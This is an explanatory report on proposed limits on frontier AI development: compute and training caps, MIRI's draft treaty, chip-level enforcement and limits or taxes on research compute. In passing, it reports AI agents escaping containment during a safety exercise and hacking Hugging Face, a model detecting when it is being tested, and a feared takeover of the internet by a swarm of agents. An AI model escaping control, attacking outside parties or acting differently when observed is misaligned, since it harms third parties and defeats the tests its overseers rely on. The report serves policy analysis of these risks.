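# Caps on compute, capability and deployment as limits on frontier AI development

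## What a cap on AI development can limit

A cap on AI development is a numerical limit on companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It could limit the calculations in one training run, the computing a company uses for research, a model's score on a test of ability, or the amount of work that people hand over to finished models. Supporters of caps want to slow the advance of frontier AI so that safety research and public oversight have time to catch up, but they disagree about which number to limit. The choice matters because developers can often make up for a limit on one thing by using another. For example, a company that may not train a bigger model can look for a better training method, and one that may not sell its best model can still use it in-house. As of early December 2026, no US federal law sets such a cap.

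### Operations and operations per second

Most proposals start from compute, the computing work that goes into building or running AI. Two similarly named units measure it. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a total in which each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers counts as one operation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip or data center can perform each second.

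Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It used Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the numerical precision common in training. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 40% of that peak, 16,000 of them perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and finish the run in about 5.9 million seconds, or a little under ten weeks.

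A tenth as many chips could do the same job in just under two years. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts the total computation that goes into a model, however long the developer takes. If the limit is in FLOP/s, it restricts the size of the machine, and a developer can still reach any total by running the machine for long enough. In practice, taking longer puts the developer at a disadvantage, because rivals' methods and chips improve in the meantime.

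### Why more compute has meant more capability

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software feeds the network text, measures how well it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations cited above (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). With more compute, a developer can train a larger network, use more text, or do both.

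Researchers found by experiment that larger networks trained on more text are more useful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this as general performance improving predictably with compute. The pattern holds best for broad measures such as prediction error, and is a weaker guide to when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as breaking into a corporate network. Compute used after training also matters, since a model that works longer on a hard problem tends to solve it more often.

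Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI development, alongside data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is the easiest of the three for governments to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method, but AI chips are physical objects that a few firms make and that developers run by the thousand in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An inspector can find such a building, count the chips and deny someone access to it.

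A compute cap limits capability less as the other ingredients of AI development improve. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as researchers find better network designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Sastry and colleagues point to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors worked with roughly the data and compute already available to others. If better methods double algorithmic efficiency, a developer under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP can build a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit took effect. Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares such a limit to rationing a car's fuel while engineers keep improving the engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivaled the best American ones using what was reportedly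 a fraction of the compute.

One response is to measure capability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so Epoch can compare models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks.

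### One model from experiment to use

Before a developer can build a model, it needs chips and somewhere to run them, so a cap could first apply to total computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a blunt version of such a cap in the US Senate in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers.

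Once its chips are in place, the developer runs experiments. Researchers train many small models to compare designs and data mixtures, and they use existing models to generate training data. Increasingly, they also have AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) write the code and run the tests. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents now work about three days for every day its human researchers work. The developer's research compute includes the compute used for all of this and for the training runs themselves. A cap could limit all of it, or only the part that AI systems use while doing research. Most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from experiments, so some people want to limit them as well as the large runs that follow.

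A training cap limits the compute that may be used to train any one model. It needs careful drafting because training has several phases. The developer first trains the network to predict text, then refines it on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that succeeds. If the cap covers only the first phase, the developer can shift effort into the later ones.

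Next, staff test the result. A capability ceiling applies at this point, forbidding any model that scores above a stated level. Unless the developer tests intermediate versions during training or can forecast the final score, it will learn that a model is forbidden only after building it. Rodriguez notes that hackers could then steal the model or that it might try to escape. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face in search of answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A rule that applied only once a model was sold to customers would have taken effect too late to prevent this.

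Deployment, the running of a trained model, usually begins inside the company, where employees give the new model real work, including work on its successor. This internal use is also research compute, so it may fall under both a deployment cap and a compute cap, or under neither if the drafters of each leave it to the other. A regulator could limit how much a company uses its models this way, or bar such use for models above a certain capability.

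External deployment, to customers, is the most visible step and the one where the US government has already intervened. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. When officials found comparable capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to postpone its general release and offer it in tiers with limited access. Those decisions applied to particular models, whereas a cap on deployment would fix a quantity in advance, such as the total compute on which a company may run its strongest models.

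### Three kinds of quantity, and the difference between a cap and a threshold

At any stage, there are three ways to add up what a cap on a total limits. For example, a developer might use 100 units of compute in a month: 80 to run a weak model for customers, 15 to run a strong model for customers, and 5 to run the strong model as an automated AI researcher.

- The raw total is 100. Every unit counts the same, whatever it runs.
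- A capability-weighted total multiplies each unit by a weight that rises with the model's capability. With invented weights of 1 for the weak model and 10 for the strong one, the total is 80 + 200, or 280.
- A hazardous subset counts only the part that someone judges most dangerous. If that is automated AI research, the figure is 5.

If the developer then moves 10 units of customer traffic from the weak model to the strong one, the raw total stays at 100 and the hazardous subset stays at 5, but the weighted total rises to 370. Unlike limits on these totals, a capability ceiling applies to each model separately and does not restrict how much the model is used.

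Developers may cross a threshold, unlike a cap, but doing so triggers a duty. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts by default as posing systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took almost four times that much compute. Meta was still free to train it, whereas a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would have made the model illegal.

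Some proposals lie between the two. Rodriguez describes safety checkpoints under which a company may keep building until a model shows a dangerous ability, and must then prove that it can control the model. If the company succeeds, work continues with little delay; otherwise it must stop making the model more powerful, and the threshold becomes a cap. The scheme depends entirely on the quality of the proof. Rodriguez is pessimistic about this because testers found that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model could detect that it was being tested, which makes its good behavior in those tests weak evidence.

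### Why caps became a live question in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories wanted to be able to slow development, arguing that no single company or country can do so alone.

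In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities (Amodei, 2026). The first, he writes, is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, a personal forecast for which he offers no calculation. In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce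 the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step includes limits on the rate of progress, but Amodei gives no figure for them and says that pacing does not mean halting training. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that one international agreement he considers is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he likens to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that the cooperation the plan needs is "highly unrealistic". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone.

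In Congress, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced a much stricter proposal on September 3. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their published summary, defines the banned systems as those that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition sets a capability ceiling in words, and the ceiling is lower than the bill's name suggests, since superintelligence usually means something well beyond human level. The summary doesn't specify which test would show that a model had reached the ceiling.

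The two leading American developers moved toward caps in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and Amodei proposed legal limits tied to capability. Neither named a value, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

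President Donald Trump opposes all of this. In September he dismissed calls for guardrails, saying the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). The accord he signed that month with the heads of the large AI companies is voluntary. On November 19 he told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). But his administration is willing to restrict compute that would serve a rival. Days before those remarks, the Commerce Department tightened the rules that keep Chinese companies from accessing advanced chips in Southeast Asian and Brazilian data centers.

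The Democratic majorities elected in the midterms are too small to enact a cap over Trump's veto without Republican votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat backed a cap, which is far from certain, the party would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) suggests that some skeptical Republicans might help with some kind of guardrails. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

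## Fixed limits on training runs and computing capacity

The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic made in November 2026 did not specify numerical limits. Researchers outside the companies had already published specific limits on raw compute. Their plans cap the number of operations that go into a model and, in some cases, the size or speed of a machine.

### The case for counting operations

A regulator can apply a compute limit before training begins. Suppose a developer plans to train a network with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the run will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, both the developer and the regulator can tell from the plan that the run would be illegal, but not what the model would be able to do.

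*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. They consider it risky to wait for test results, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one.

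Testers also look mainly for dangers they have already thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations cannot cover unknown ways for a model to fail, whereas a compute limit applies whatever the danger turns out to be. The paper also considers other hardware measures, such as how fast chips read memory or exchange data. These affect how quickly a cluster can train a model but vary too much between systems to make a clear trigger.

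A compute limit also depends on hardware that governments can trace. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. A government can therefore find out who could exceed a compute limit by starting with a small number of factories and tracing their deliveries.

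A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they did not have to define an unacceptably destructive bomb. Similarly, under MIRI's draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove what the model could do or what its developer intended.

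### MIRI's two lines

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty with commentary. The US and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would not. A version presented at a conference in 2026 keeps both thresholds.

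The ban starts well below even the 2025 frontier. Meta used 38 times the permitted compute to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were much cheaper to train, took about four and five times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods will make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They point out that governments have accepted limits below their existing holdings before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the US and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

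Before a run in the middle band, a developer must report its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model begins to show worrying abilities. It can also exempt work that its director considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Although a large run can be banned without judging capability, approving a smaller run or exempting a larger one requires a good deal of such judgment.

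### What counts toward the limit

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition excludes compute that a developer uses to run a finished model for customers.

A developer might argue that an operation on 8-bit numbers should count as half an operation on more precise 16-bit numbers, because an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The draft rules this out by counting either the operations the chips actually performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

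Post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training, has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The same limit applies to any further training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many of these models are public or soon will be. Governments cannot recall a model once its weights are public, but they can try to stop people from improving it with large amounts of compute.

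Article IV applies the post-training limit to each run and has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could propose ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, which together come to almost 10²⁴. Each run would need approval, so the inspectors could refuse, but none would exceed the limit.

### From operations to chips and days

To convert a FLOP limit into time, divide it by the useful operations that a cluster performs in a day:

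days = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 86,400)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues assume H100 chips, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 50% utilization it performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen chips perform 1.37 × 10²¹ operations in a day, so they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

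| Limit | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (permission needed) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 11 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 28 hours | 1.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 12 days | 18 hours | 2.8 hours |

With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, every time in the table would be about two and a half times as long.

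Someone with 16 chips would have to run them continuously for two years to exceed the FLOP limit, and the resulting model would probably be obsolete by then, whereas the owner of a data center with 100,000 chips could exceed it in an afternoon. That would not immediately produce a dangerous model, since a run a thousand times larger would occupy the same chips for almost four months. But because large operators can exceed a FLOP limit so quickly, it restrains them only if someone monitors their chips.

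### Declared sites and restricted research

The draft therefore requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a site that its government has declared to the coalition. The coalition would monitor how the owners use the chips. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work on the same job.

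The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but may find the search quite difficult below 100. They would still consider lowering the threshold to 8. The rule would not cap how many chips a country may own, as long as it declares them. A separate clause would let the coalition's governing council limit annual chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

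The draft also restricts research, because developers could otherwise get more capability from the same compute. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that nobody may fund, teach or publish. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

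Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here by citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a 16-chip threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

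The technical body may test models from the permitted range to see whether they are becoming more capable for the same compute. Its director can change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. At first, the council's only members are the US and China, and each has a veto. Either could therefore block approval of an emergency reduction, which would restore the looser limit even if the tests had shown it to be too high.

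### A higher limit, with a limit on speed

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes much higher limits. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, would begin with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which a system runs. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with very roughly 1,000 H100s, so the speed cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

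Aguirre's cap on total compute is a thousand times MIRI's, and he believed that no existing model had reached it when he wrote. His cap is higher because Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, while Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence but leave room for powerful tools. For dangerous systems below the caps, he would rely on liability law and licensing. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He concedes that unless the cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) from causing serious disruption.

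Unlike a training cap, the speed cap limits how much work a finished model can do at once. It applies to a whole system of connected models, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing a job among many copies.

A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s still allows a great deal of work. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights needs 10¹² operations per token and could produce 100 million tokens per second under the cap. If each agent writes 100 tokens per second, a million agents could work together within the cap. On these invented but plausible figures, a swarm of a thousand agents, about the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face, would use a thousandth of the permitted speed, which is below the level at which reporting begins. Aguirre describes both caps as starting points that regulators can adjust, and the speed cap would have to be much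 lower to restrain such a swarm.

### Building the limit into the chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on making a compute cap hard to break more than on where to set it. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as examples from other regulatory proposals but do not choose a cap themselves. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a set of controls on chips and their supply chain that would let governments stop training above whatever level they choose.

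One way to enforce a limit would be to seal a secure processor in with each AI chip to count its operations. Whenever the chip passed on an intermediate result, the processor would attach a digital receipt for the compute used to produce it so far. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, and the hardware would halt a run that was about to exceed its limit. This would make a breach physically difficult as well as illegal, but the hardware needs several more years of research. A simpler version, which could be ready within a year, would use a software update to give each chip a budget of operations. Once the chip had used its budget, the owner would need a new license. However, well-funded owners might tamper with the software, and a developer could get around limits on individual chips by splitting a large run into many small ones.

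Production quotas would limit computing capacity more directly. Governments would decide how many high-performance chips manufacturers may make each year, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs. Regulators would not need to know how the chips are used, but because a quota would not distinguish between uses, a shortage would affect hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI companies. Quotas would also take time to work, because chips already in use would keep running.

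Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the training limit using broad capability tests. The panel could lower the limit when a model matched an earlier one's score with less compute, perhaps halving it if the new model needed half as much. They consider these tests too unreliable to trigger a pause directly, but would use them to help set the limit that does, with a substantial safety margin to allow for errors.

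### What the limits would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developers could keep building specialized tools. This answers only part of the objection. A hospital could keep its software for reading scans, but it would never get a more capable general model that might have helped its doctors with many other problems. Scher and colleagues accept such losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or thinks a halt would do little to reduce it, has much less reason to accept them.

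They also concede that governments could abuse the powers the agreement gives them to track researchers, monitor training runs and centralize computing, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They believe that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control would make abuse less likely, but Washington and Beijing would initially hold that control. The monitoring would also begin at once and could last for decades, whereas the concentration of power they fear depends on someone solving a control problem that they think developers are not on track to solve.

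As a last resort, the agreement would let a country sabotage or bomb data centers if it had credible evidence that someone was using them to try to build superintelligence. The other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues want this in writing because they think clear consequences deter violations, but it also means that a mistaken accusation could start a war.

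Aguirre expects objections to his plan over privacy and surveillance. In Keep the Future Human, he answers that only a few large companies would face new requirements, and that the chips could report how much computing they do without revealing data or models. He is less confident about how long the caps would last. As chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing speed applies to ever smaller clusters, eventually perhaps to single chips, and better methods may force regulators to lower the compute cap or may make it irrelevant.

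MIRI's draft treaty has a more immediate problem, which is that AI has changed since it was written. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to advance the creation of superintelligence, so they focused the draft on stopping new training. A year later, OpenAI reported that its agents were working more hours than its human researchers. A treaty adopted now would leave such models in use. Its research ban would forbid using them to develop better AI, but Scher and colleagues expect it to be much harder to check what a model is working on than whether someone is training a new one.

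## Limits on the compute used for AI research

MIRI's research ban depends on officials deciding which ideas are too dangerous to study. A limit on research compute avoids that decision, because researchers may pursue any idea but have limited compute to test it.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) calls limits on research compute the closest thing to a speed brake on AI. He isn't sure that a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but he wants governments to have a workable design ready. He argues that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from experiments inside AI companies, while outsiders contribute smaller improvements, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer.

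A training cap alone can leave more compute for those experiments. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 of them for its final training run, the one that produces the released model. If a training cap halves that run, the company has five more units for experiments. Its next model will be smaller, but its search for better methods will speed up slightly. A cap on research compute limits the combined compute used for the run and the experiments.

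Training caps do slow the search in one way, because some methods work only in large models. Calero's example is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. He doubts that any number of experiments would have made reasoning work in a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Where the one-tenth estimate comes from

Calero puts final training runs at about 10% of research compute. The figure comes from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending on rented computing. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which made the research total $2 billion. It then combined research with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. Of the resulting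 $5 billion, about $500 million went to the final runs of released models.

Much of that $500 million is an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Epoch is unlikely to have erred in the same direction on all three assumptions, but the true share could be well above or below a tenth. The spending totals are also uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended.

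Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

These are shares of spending, but a regulator would probably count operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully planned final run. If they averaged 40% of peak speed in final runs and 20% in other research, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of operations. The other research also includes generating training data and training models that the company never releases, so not all of it is a search for better methods. Calero warns that the ratio may change. The evidence supports his claim that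 a training cap misses most research compute, but three companies are too few to establish a standard figure of one-tenth.

MiniMax's higher share may show that a company behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works. Denain and Wu consider this possible but note that Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the pattern. If this explanation is right, a limit on research compute would slow leaders more than imitators, at least until the imitators ran out of new work to copy.

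### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a limit on research compute in August 2026, about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several options, which it calls tentative. One option is to set allocation floors that require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That leaves about 5% for capability research, including training runs.

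The first floor lets companies keep earning money from their chips. If the government raised it to 100%, companies could do no frontier training, and the rule would amount to a pause. AI Futures Project suggests such a pause as a stopgap while officials prepare the floors. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply during it.

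The second floor requires a definition of safety research, which is difficult because much work advances both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A company also knows far more than a regulator about what its experiments are for. AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check mainly that the company publishes the work. The company would then have little reason to use this compute for capability research, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

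Full publication could make the safety research less useful. Researchers need to study the systems that companies build, but a company won't let them use its best code if rivals can then read it. AI Futures Project proposes publishing all results by default, and all code apart from agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would ensure that any advance in capabilities was still published. The floor would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress.

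Publishing a discovery takes away the company's private gain from it, but everyone can still use it. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, though no rule required them to, and rivals built an industry on it. AI Futures Project expects some leakage of this kind. When it models the floors, it assumes the safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability research would.

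The customer floor also has a gap, because running a model produces training data. If a customer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, the agent may try several solutions until the software passes its tests. The record of which attempts failed and which one worked is just what a developer needs for reinforcement learning. The developer could also arrange for another firm to generate such records as a paying customer and sell them back. In both cases, compute in the 70% would be used for research. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from training on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers, and from buying AI-generated data from outside. The ban would also stop some harmless improvements, such as training on users' conversations to correct a mistake that thousands of them have reported.

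AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once AI has fully automated software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this automation range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to impose aggressive limits now, but all favor trying milder ones, particularly a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

### An absolute cap with a tax below it

Calero's design, published in June 2026, would cap the number of operations each company could use for research in a year, rather than the share of its compute. The count would include failed experiments, and regulators would add up the compute of related firms so that a company couldn't escape the cap by splitting up.

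Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their research compute. Calero doesn't propose rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the cap is 100 units and the first 20 are tax-free, to spare small companies. The tax is 10% of the cost of compute on the next 30 units, 50% on the 30 after that and 200% on the last 20. A company that uses 60 units pays a tax equal to the price of 8 units, and one that uses all 100 pays a tax equal to the price of 58. Each of the last 20 units costs the company three times the market price, so it will run only the experiments it values most.

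A training cap supplements a cap on research compute by preventing a company from putting its whole research allowance into a single large run. The training cap would also take effect sooner, since cutting experiments slows progress only after the company has used up the improvements it has already found. And if a company tried to pass off research as customer service, a single large run would be harder to hide than thousands of small experiments.

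Companies could get a larger research allowance by having a safety case approved. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give companies a reason to do safety work. Reviewers would have to judge the argument, and companies would have a strong incentive to make a weak one look convincing. But if the reviewers couldn't agree, the company would stay under the ordinary cap.

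### Caps for sudden harm and taxes for gradual harm

Calero uses both a tax and a cap because each leaves the regulator uncertain about something different. A regulator who sets a tax knows what an extra unit of compute will cost a company but can only guess how much the company will buy. With a cap, the regulator knows the maximum amount but can only guess how much the limit will cost the economy. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed the same choice in 1974, using pollution as one of his examples.

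Suppose officials expect a tax to hold research compute to 90 units, but companies value the research more than expected and buy 110. If catastrophe becomes likely above 100 units, the mistake could be disastrous, and a cap at 90 would have prevented it. If each unit instead does about the same modest harm, the extra 20 units are tolerable, and a cap at 90 might be worse because it would block research worth far more than the harm it causes. Calero therefore prefers caps for loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and taxes for broader social harms that people can adapt to given time. For job losses, he proposes a separate tax on the use of more capable models.

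The argument for caps applies less well to research compute than to model size. A company with a fixed research allowance keeps making discoveries, so it can still reach a dangerous capability, only later. Calero responds that nobody knows where the dangerous capabilities lie, and that slower progress gives testers a chance to notice one as it emerges, before the next model goes well beyond it. His cap only slows progress, so somebody still has to act on what the testers find.

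Calero sees other advantages in taxes. They let the most valuable research continue and raise money that governments can spend on reducing the risks. They also become less restrictive automatically, because companies will pay more as better AI makes research more profitable. That relieves pressure to abandon the rules, but it also means the taxes do less to slow research over time. More troublingly, Calero acknowledges that the companies willing to pay most may be the ones doing the most dangerous work. A developer that expects its agents to build a much better successor could decide that even a 200% tax is worth paying.

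He also has doubts about cap-and-trade, under which companies buy and sell permits within an overall limit. It suits carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted. But a computing operation used for automated research at a frontier laboratory may be much more dangerous than one at a start-up, so a trade between them could raise the total risk without raising the total compute.

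### A share of compute or a fixed amount

The AI Futures Project's floors limit capability research to a share of each company's compute, so the amount allowed grows whenever the company adds chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half for research. The floors cut its capability research from 50 units to 5, a tenfold reduction. If its total compute then grows 2.6 times a year, an assumed rate, the amounts change as follows:

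| Years after the limit starts | Total compute | Research with no limit (50%) | Research at a 5% share | Research under a fixed cap of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 260 | 130 | 13 | 5 |
| 2 | 676 | 338 | 34 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,758 | 879 | 88 | 5 |

At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 2.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 2.6), which brings the company back to 50 units. It is then doing as much research as before the floors took effect, but still only a tenth of what it would have done without them. If compute only doubled each year, the return to 50 units would take 3.3 years.

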